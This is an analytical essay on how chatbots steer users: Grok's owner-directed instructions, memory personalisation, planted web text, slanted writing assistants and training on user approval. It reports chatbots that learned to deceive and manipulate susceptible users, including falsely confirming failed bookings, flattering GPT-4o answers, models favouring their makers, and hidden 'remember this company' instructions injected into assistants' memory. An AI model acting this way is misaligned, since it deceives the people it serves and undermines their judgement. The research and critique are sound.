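In 2025, when someone asked xAI's chatbot Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, disliked this answer and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's worries, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The direction came from xAI's owner rather than an outside abuser, and Grok passed it on to whoever asked.

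### Where a company can intervene

A company can start directing users by choosing the text that trains its model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk invited users of X, his social network, to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning things that are politically incorrect but true. Even if every reply was true, the people who answered were hardly a cross-section of the public, and a model can pick up a slant from true statements if the people who chose them share one.

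Companies also write the guidelines for the people who rate a model's answers. If the guidelines favour an answer about abortion that lays out both sides over one that agrees with the user, the model tends to give even-handed answers on subjects the raters never saw. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that whoever writes the guidelines has to decide which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve to be heard.

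Standing instructions work faster, because a company can edit one sentence and change the answers all users get that same day. It can also add a classifier, a program that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters an answer before the user sees it. Companies disclose only part of what these instructions, classifiers and filters do.

A memory feature lets a company direct each user differently. The software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the start of new ones, so a user who mentioned a nut allergy in March gets safe recipes in June. It could also save the user's politics. To test what chatbots do with such knowledge within a single conversation, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which otherwise identical users revealed a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with everyone,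 while Google's Gemma took no position. Anthropic's Claude answered 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda calls these patterns policies, though he accepts that some of this behaviour emerges in training. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want Claude to answer conservatives more often.

### What xAI changed in Grok

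In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's standing instructions kept it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction, but in April Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspects that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way. That is possible, but Grok's answers also depend on the posts and articles it finds, which change over time.

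People noticed Grok's "white genocide" answers in May because they appeared in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. Far fewer people would have noticed if the instruction behind them had affected only questions about South Africa. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern on 14 May, the day it began. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the unauthorised change had got round the company's review. xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

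xAI made the July changes itself. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give politically incorrect answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that xAI had also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the line about political incorrectness. It told Grok on 11 July not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and restored the withdrawn line on 15 July.

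The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive sets of instructions. Under the May instructions, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July instructions, it answered that the left had been. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Standing instructions can evidently be changed quickly, but their effects are hard to control. xAI also offered businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral. That comparison comes close to a controlled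 experiment, and it suggests that xAI's instructions were the main cause of the slant.

The programmer Simon Willison found that Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes similar behaviour when the news agency asked whether people should colonise Mars. Yet the standing instructions reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". xAI said that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it had searched for what xAI or Musk thought to match the company's view. If that is right, Musk's opinions set the direction of those answers although nobody had decided that they should.

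### Grok and its rivals in 2026

A year later, Grok's answers still did not consistently match Musk's politics. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test of six models in which Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, compared with 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers outnumbered them. On transgender rights it gave only right-wing arguments, in line with Musk's views. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, but a match on one topic could be chance.

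Timoneda found that Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. A score for average bias would not have shown this change.

In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked two newer models, Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to name one candidate in each of 479 American races for Congress or governor, three times per race. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI also lean towards a party?"), analyzes the published data. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. At least one of them must be slanted by any single standard of neutrality. But Grok refused to name a candidate about a quarter of the time, and GPT about a fifth. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused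 all three times in 441 races, and GPT in 43.

These results come from the versions that businesses build into their own products. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Every request to Grok also contained about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of words, that Convovo had not written and could neither read nor remove. These may have been standing instructions from xAI. If so, a business that builds a voting guide on Grok would pass on instructions it has never seen.

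Protecting their reputation gives companies a more ordinary motive than politics for influencing users. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comment in 25 ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI commented disproportionately favourably on their own makers. Those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. One story was about Grok's habit of consulting Musk's posts. When asked how a user should change their behaviour towards xAI because of it, Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and called the habit a "transient reasoning quirk".

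Finke and Casper measured the favouritism on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI scored 0.15. A user reading one answer could not detect a bias that small, because a mild judgement of one story may be correct. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, produced it by accident or trained models that acquired a goal of their own.

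### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

All these tests examined what the models wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both with a writing assistant, a program that suggests how to continue a sentence. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without the assistant. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

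People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Few participants just accepted whatever appeared. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Most did not notice the slant. Even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

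*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested more topics. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with suggestions that favoured the tests. Those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. About 30 percent of the people shown suggestions never accepted one, but their opinions shifted too.

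In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards.

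The writing assistants' half-point shift is roughly as large as the one Velez and colleagues got from a single overt conversation, and far larger than the one from their chatbot's covert remarks. This is probably because the user is already writing about the subject, so a writing assistant doesn't have to bring it up. But the researchers gave their assistants a much stronger slant than a company could easily get away with. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help.

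### Planted text and advertisements

People outside the company can also direct users by publishing text for chatbots to find. Some campaign strategists format their pages for chatbots, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions candidates who benefit without trying, because they talk more to the local press and on social media. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* tested the effect of the underlying material by slanting search results for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, more than a flattering tone did. Participants who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected, so planted text probably works best on obscure questions.

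A group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network has published millions of articles that few people read, apparently so that chatbots will pick them up. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues later found that chatbots did so in only 5 percent of answers, mainly on questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. The tests used different questions, and NewsGuard based its questions on claims the network was spreading.

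An owner's slant can spread to rival chatbots in the same way. Grok writes xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Where Wikipedia neutrally states that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law against most abortions, Grokipedia's version begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

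Businesses have tried to plant text in chatbots' memory as well. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions into buttons offering to summarise a web page with AI. A click opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, the user could get recommendations slanted towards the company weeks later, with no reason to connect them to the button.

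Advertisers can also pay to appear openly. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It labelled them, placed them below the answers and promised that they would not influence the answers. Anthropic promised the same month to keep Claude free of advertising. As long as OpenAI keeps its promise, these advertisements resemble those beside a newspaper article, except that OpenAI may choose them based on what the user has just confided. If a sponsor could pay to change the answer, the user could not tell the advice from the advertising. Rosenberg (2026), chief scientist at Unanimous AI, wants the law to require chatbots to disclose whenever they speak for a sponsor, though he would prefer a ban on conversational advertising.

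### Misuse and steering in one event

Suppose a drug company secretly paid for a chatbot to play down a painkiller's side effects, knowing that some patients would be harmed. The company would be misusing the chatbot to steer patients, because when a patient asked about headaches, the company rather than the patient would decide what she came to believe about the painkiller. Someone who says that AI is only a tool and someone who says that AI shapes its users could therefore both be right about this chatbot.

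Misuse and steering can each occur without the other. If nobody believed Grok's statements about South Africa, the person who changed its instructions may have misused Grok without steering anyone. Musk says he is correcting a left-wing bias. If he is sincere, he intends no harm and his changes are not misuse, but Grok still steers the users who believe it. Rules that cover only misuse would not cover steering by an owner who means well.

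Brookings, an American think tank, argues correctly that developers cannot remove political bias entirely and that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted. Every developer could therefore be accused of steering users, so steering alone is not grounds for complaint. A better reason for complaint is that a company would be unwilling to tell users what it had done. xAI publicly disowned the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump soon after users found it. A published rule to present both sides of a dispute may also change people's opinions, but users can read the rule and object to it.

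### Owners of other media

Newspapers and television channels have always had owners with their own aims, and societies have lived with that. Research on media is also somewhat reassuring. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, recalls that since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, sociologists have repeatedly found that media have little direct influence on opinions. People mostly take their opinions from those around them, a few of whom read the news and discuss it with the rest. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers from AI, so a company that slants its chatbot risks losing customers to competitors.

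Both safeguards work less well when each user gets a private answer. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so a rival can criticize it and a friend can point out what it left out. Only one person may see a chatbot's answer, and that person's friends may have received different answers to the same question. Customers also can't punish a slant they don't notice, and most people in the experiments with writing assistants did not notice one.

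A chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can also respond to its user. Rosenberg compares an ordinary tool to a bicycle, which amplifies what the rider does and leaves the rider in control. He argues that a conversational system forms a loop with the user, because it observes each reaction and can adjust what it says next. He is mostly worried about future assistants in glasses and earbuds, and he offers an argument rather than measurements. The large British study that Simon describes gives a reason to doubt his argument, since tailoring added little to the persuasive effect. A chatbot can still answer the particular objection a user raises.

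Disclosure, the usual remedy for slanted media, may not be enough here. A warning about bias did not protect the people in Williams-Ceci's experiment, and a label naming a sponsor might fail too. Outsiders can learn some of what a chatbot tells people in private by sending in scripted users, as Timoneda did, and comparing the replies. But the results are reliable only until the company next edits the chatbot's instructions.

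## Influence that nobody intended

Grok's answers were slanted because Musk wanted different answers and xAI changed its instructions, but nobody seems to have wanted the Dutch chatbots to favour two parties. A system can also steer people without anyone intending it to when its developers reward it for how people respond, such as by watching longer or giving an answer a thumbs-up. It can earn more reward by serving the wishes people already have, or by changing people so that they respond more.

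### Serving a taste or changing it

Suppose a video app recommends one video a day to a user named Ana, and the company scores the app's software by how many minutes she watches. Ana likes gardening and always watches ten minutes of a gardening video. She watches only four minutes of the first video in which people shout at each other. But each quarrel makes her a little more interested in the next, so after *k* of them she watches:

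min(20, 4 + 2*k*) minutes

Over ten days, the app could show her only gardening or only quarrels:

gardening: 10 × 10 = 100 minutes

quarrels: 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 128 minutes

The quarrel videos produce fewer minutes on each of the first three days but more in total. After a week both plans have produced 70 minutes, so changing Ana's taste improves the software's score only if the company measures it over more than a week. To do this, the software needs only a record of which sequences of videos produced more minutes, not a concept of taste.

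Software that always picks the best video for the current day would show Ana a gardening video every day. But most recommenders also show something new occasionally, and after four videos of quarrels, Ana would watch 12 minutes of the fifth. From then on, even software that picks only for the current day would show her only quarrels.

The example assumes that watching quarrel videos makes people want more of them, and the evidence for this kind of effect is mixed. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and slanted its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. Their political opinions hardly changed. But the exposure was short, so the experiments could have missed a slow change like Ana's.

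### Two formal versions

Learning software usually assumes that its predictions have no effect on the people it makes them about. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when this is false. If *P*ₜ describes the mix of users and tastes at time *t*, and *a*ₜ is what the software shows them, then in effect:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

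Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by learning more about the users, but the score also rises if their tastes narrow or the unpredictable users leave.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines a hidden incentive as one that the software does not act on. The researchers tested for such incentives with a small game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which one choice gives a higher reward now and the other raises the reward at the next step. Software that ignores its influence on the future always takes the immediate gain. Some of the learners stopped doing so once the researchers added an outer layer of training that kept whichever versions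 had scored best over a longer period. An engineer could add such a layer just to improve accuracy, and the software could then start acting on an incentive to change users that nobody had noticed.

The proposed remedy is to run several copies of the software and swap users between them at every step. If one copy shows Ana quarrels on Monday, a different copy serves her on Tuesday and gets credit for any extra minutes she spends. This removes the first copy's reward for changing her, and nobody has to define manipulation. The remedy would be harder to apply to a chatbot that remembers each user, because the memory is useful only if the same system stays with the same person.

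Carroll and colleagues asked which of a person's changing tastes a system ought to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state and receives a reward *R*. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for what the person currently values, and let the system's actions change it:

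total reward = Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

If the minutes measure how much Ana likes a video, a quarrel video is worth 4 by her original taste and 20 by her taste after watching ten of them. Which plan is better for her therefore depends on whether it is judged by her original taste or her later one.

| Taste used to score all ten days | Gardening only | Quarrels only |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's taste on each day | 100 | 128 |
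| Her taste at the start | 100 | 40 |
| Her taste at the end of that plan | 100 | 200 |

Scoring by Ana's original taste would protect her from the quarrels, but it would also keep her on gardening videos after she had taken up the cello without the system's influence. A stricter standard would let the system influence her only if every version of her that could result would prefer that influence to the system doing nothing. This would rule out much ordinary help, since a good music teacher also changes what a pupil likes, and some possible version of that pupil would rather have been left alone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each could either permit influence people would not want or be too cautious to use. Limiting how far ahead a system plans helped only partly.

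### Training on the approval of simulated users

Developers can train a chatbot to win users' approval as well as to keep them chatting longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting the chatbot talked with users about their personal problems, and in another it helped them make bookings. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Some encouraged a user's drug habit, and some told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

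In one version of the experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The chatbots still learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The same model could learn both behaviours because its answers depend on what the user has written, and each behaviour scored best with the group that received it.

Such a model is hard to catch. If 2 percent of conversations go wrong and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing none of the bad ones is:

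0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent

Williams and colleagues also tried adding more safety training and having another model filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbots sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

These results show that a model trained on users' approval can learn to exploit a weakness in them if one exists. They give little evidence of how common the weakness is, because the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour. A real traveller whose booking had failed would find out at the hotel, and most people rate very few of a chatbot's answers. Still, real users' ratings can also reward bad behaviour. In a study of Claude conversations, users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to undermine their judgement than to others.

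### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already started using such ratings. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of absurd praise. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required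 before a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the new version.

The explanation is in OpenAI's interest, since an accident sounds better than a plan. It is still believable, because it matches what happened to the simulated users and because a company that wanted this flattery would hardly have removed it within days. Training pushed the model toward flattery using the approval of millions of users, who never asked for flattery as a policy. The episode was an accident, but a somewhat careless one, because people at OpenAI chose the reward and released the model despite the testers' doubts.

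Not all users welcomed less flattering models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a warmer companion that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. A developer that removes flattery may therefore lose customers to one that keeps it.

### How much chatbots flatter and what it does

The marketing news site PPC Land reports that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no in 47,000 conversations analyzed by the Washington Post. This ratio proves little, because people may mostly ask questions whose answer is yes. A better test changes only what the user seems to believe and checks whether the answer changes, as Timoneda did with views on abortion.

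Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven leading models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then had participants discuss a real quarrel of their own with a model that either flattered them or did not. Those who were flattered became surer that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained on their ratings would get a model that flatters more.

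Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more confident and their views more extreme. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and one that disagreed with them as biased. This makes flattery harder to notice than a slant introduced by the chatbot's owner, which annoys users who disagree with it.

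The newest measurement, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), used people's own ChatGPT accounts. Researchers at Princeton recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterms. ChatGPT answered the same election questions on each participant's account, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The models were not told which answers had drawn on memory.

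The repeated questions matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The answers seem to have differed in emphasis, since the Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial change in their tone or sources.

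No single user would notice an effect this small, and it may not always be a fault. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory removed a slant against their party. But a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation for the Democrat with it. The analysis is preliminary, and it measured answers rather than votes.

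Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who usually votes Republican, described ChatGPT as "kind of a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he leans towards, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026). He has noticed this, so he can allow for it. Cheng's experiment is a clearer case of steering. People who ask for advice on a quarrel have usually not ruled out apologising, and the flattery made them less inclined to do so.

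### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends about what they had shared with it, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

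The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the first such state suit on 1 June. According to ArcaMax's summary of the complaint, the state argues that agreeing with users has a business motive, because longer conversations produce more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally responsible.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Its measures include parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said it would work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for things like learning and information, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes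 a day on it. That average is weak evidence about the users the states are worried about. If nine in ten teenagers spent 5 minutes a day and the other spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

The courts have not yet tested the allegations. The states allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable, which would make this deliberate steering by an owner, like Musk's. OpenAI has said that GPT-4o's agreeableness was a side effect of a reward used in training. They could both be partly right, because a company's intentions can change as it learns. After April 2025, OpenAI knew that training on approval could produce flattery, so it could no longer call any remaining flattery a surprise. Altman told Politico in October that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl,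 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted this when she announced her suit and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it.

The states may not have to prove what OpenAI intended. They are suing under consumer protection laws, many of which forbid misleading customers about a product even if the seller meant no harm. The states are seeking penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. A similar approach succeeded against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media.

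### Wrong facts and recommendations before the midterms

A chatbot can also mislead voters by mistake. About one in five voters told the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in September that they consult chatbots for news about elections and voting. The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The guides left out the voter's congressional district 48 percent of the time. Those that named a district got it wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 11 percent of all guides sent voters to the wrong race. ChatGPT listed a Senate election in Missouri when there was none, and Claude presented two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as rivals for the Senate.

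Some errors came from websites that other AI systems had written. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, which had the same error. The site's owner, who labels much of its content as AI-generated, described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. He has corrected the page. Neither he nor OpenAI meant to mislead voters.

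*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 on voting rules in ten states. In English, 12 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were wrong or out of date in a way that could mislead a voter. Meta's model twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. The models did much better with leading questions about election fraud, where they rejected most false claims and none endorsed more than 4 percent. Developers have probably worked harder on well-known false claims than on details such as Utah's deadline for postal ballots.

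Most of these mistakes don't push voters in a common direction, and a wrong district misleads Democrats and Republicans alike. Language is an exception, because answers in Spanish were wrong or outdated more often (18 percent) and more often left out a detail the voter needed. If people relied on these answers, Spanish speakers would lose more votes than English speakers, although no developer chose this. The figures are rough, since de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps.

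ChatGPT rarely made outright recommendations. The Princeton researchers found 2 among 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both came with memory switched on, but that would happen by chance one time in four. Johnson's experience was typical. ChatGPT compared candidates by his criteria and said it should not tell him how to vote. The business versions of Grok and GPT that Convovo tested were far less restrained. In each of these tests, the user brought up the election.

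Chatbots that do recommend parties have favoured some over others in several countries. When researchers in Denmark gave chatbots the views of fictitious voters, the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far more often than other parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). These three parties are spread across the political spectrum, as the two Dutch favourites were. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* reports that the political scientist Adam Berinsky and his colleagues at MIT thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy in the United States, though Berinsky warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

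### Manipulation without a manipulator

Some philosophers would deny that a flattering chatbot manipulates anyone unless a person meant it to. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that someone intentionally exerts by exploiting another person's weaknesses. This definition explains why manipulation is insulting, since a manipulator treats the victim as a thing to operate. It implies that the drug company that secretly pays for reassuring answers is manipulating patients, but that the April version of GPT-4o, which nobody intended to be so flattering, did not manipulate its users.

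Other accounts of manipulation do not require an intent to manipulate. Marcia Baron argued in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014) that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting something from the other person and recklessness about the means. A developer that wants approval and does not much care how its model gets it could meet this condition. In the same volume, Kate Manne described a woman who sends her relatives lavish presents that make them feel guilty for neglecting her. Manne considers the presents manipulative even though the woman would sincerely deny wanting this effect. Michael Klenk holds that influence is manipulative when whoever exerts it is indifferent to whether it shows people good reasons. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings builds in this indifference, because a sound argument and a compliment earn the same reward if each gets a thumbs-up.

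In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Christian Tarsney proposes a definition of manipulation that doesn't require a manipulator. An AI system's statement is manipulative, on this definition, if it leads people to choices they would not endorse under better conditions, such as having the relevant information and time to think. A regulator could apply this test without establishing what anyone intended. But the test seems too broad, because under the parallel test for deception, a chatbot that gave the wrong election date would be deceptive, though it would be better described as mistaken.

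Flattery differs from a mistake in its cause. Training strengthened GPT-4o's flattery because people approved of it, whereas nobody rewarded ChatGPT for putting Burke County in the wrong district. Biologists call some orchids deceptive for a comparable reason. These orchids look and smell like female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry off pollen. No orchid intends this, but the resemblance spread because of its effect on bees. By this standard, manipulation doesn't require anyone to intend it, and sycophancy is the best example so far. The Dutch slant would not qualify, because nothing suggests that training rewarded the models for moving voters. Intention still matters for blame, since a developer that did not foresee the flattery is negligent at most, while one that trained for it on purpose is a manipulator in the ordinary sense.

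The European Union's AI Act falls between these views. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel clause on systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty omits the word "purposefully".

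The Act's wording about effect appears to cover influence that nobody intended, while "purposefully" appears to exclude it. The preamble partly resolves this conflict by not requiring that the company intended the harm, though it makes an exception for distortions caused by outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control. In its guidelines, the European Commission goes further and accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it, including by gaming human feedback. On that reading, a chatbot like those of Williams and colleagues, which encouraged susceptible users' drug habits, could break the law even if its makers only wanted satisfied customers.

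The flattery of April 2025 would be a harder case, because the authorities would have to prove that it changed someone's decision and caused significant harm. A man who doesn't apologise after talking to a chatbot might not have apologised anyway. Proof would require a comparison like Cheng's, which usually only the product's developer can run.

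## Users who hand over their decisions

An owner's instructions, a planted web page or training that rewards flattery can lead a chatbot to steer users in ways they didn't ask for. Other users ask the chatbot to decide for them. A voter who photographs her ballot and fills it in exactly as a chatbot suggests is showing deference, which means acting on a system's advice without judging it for oneself, so her vote can be influenced without anyone having to get her attention or answer her objections.

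### Satnavs, doctors and love letters

A driver who follows a satnav through an unfamiliar city is delegating with checks. She lets it pick the route, but she chose the destination and will turn round if the road signs name the wrong town. If she would drive onto a closed bridge because the screen showed a road there, she is deferring to the satnav.

The driver may also forget how to read a map. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) treat losing a skill like this as harmless in itself. A navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS still gets where he wants to go. The loss matters when the person needed the skill to check the advice, since a driver who can't read a map has one less way to notice a bad route.

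A doctor can persuade a patient to take a tablet by showing him a year of high blood pressure readings and explaining that the tablet lowers the risk of a stroke. If he takes it only because she is a doctor, he is deferring to her. That may be just as sensible, because he can rely on her training and on a professional code that requires her to act in his interest. A user who defers to a chatbot has to rely on the developer's tests and published rules.

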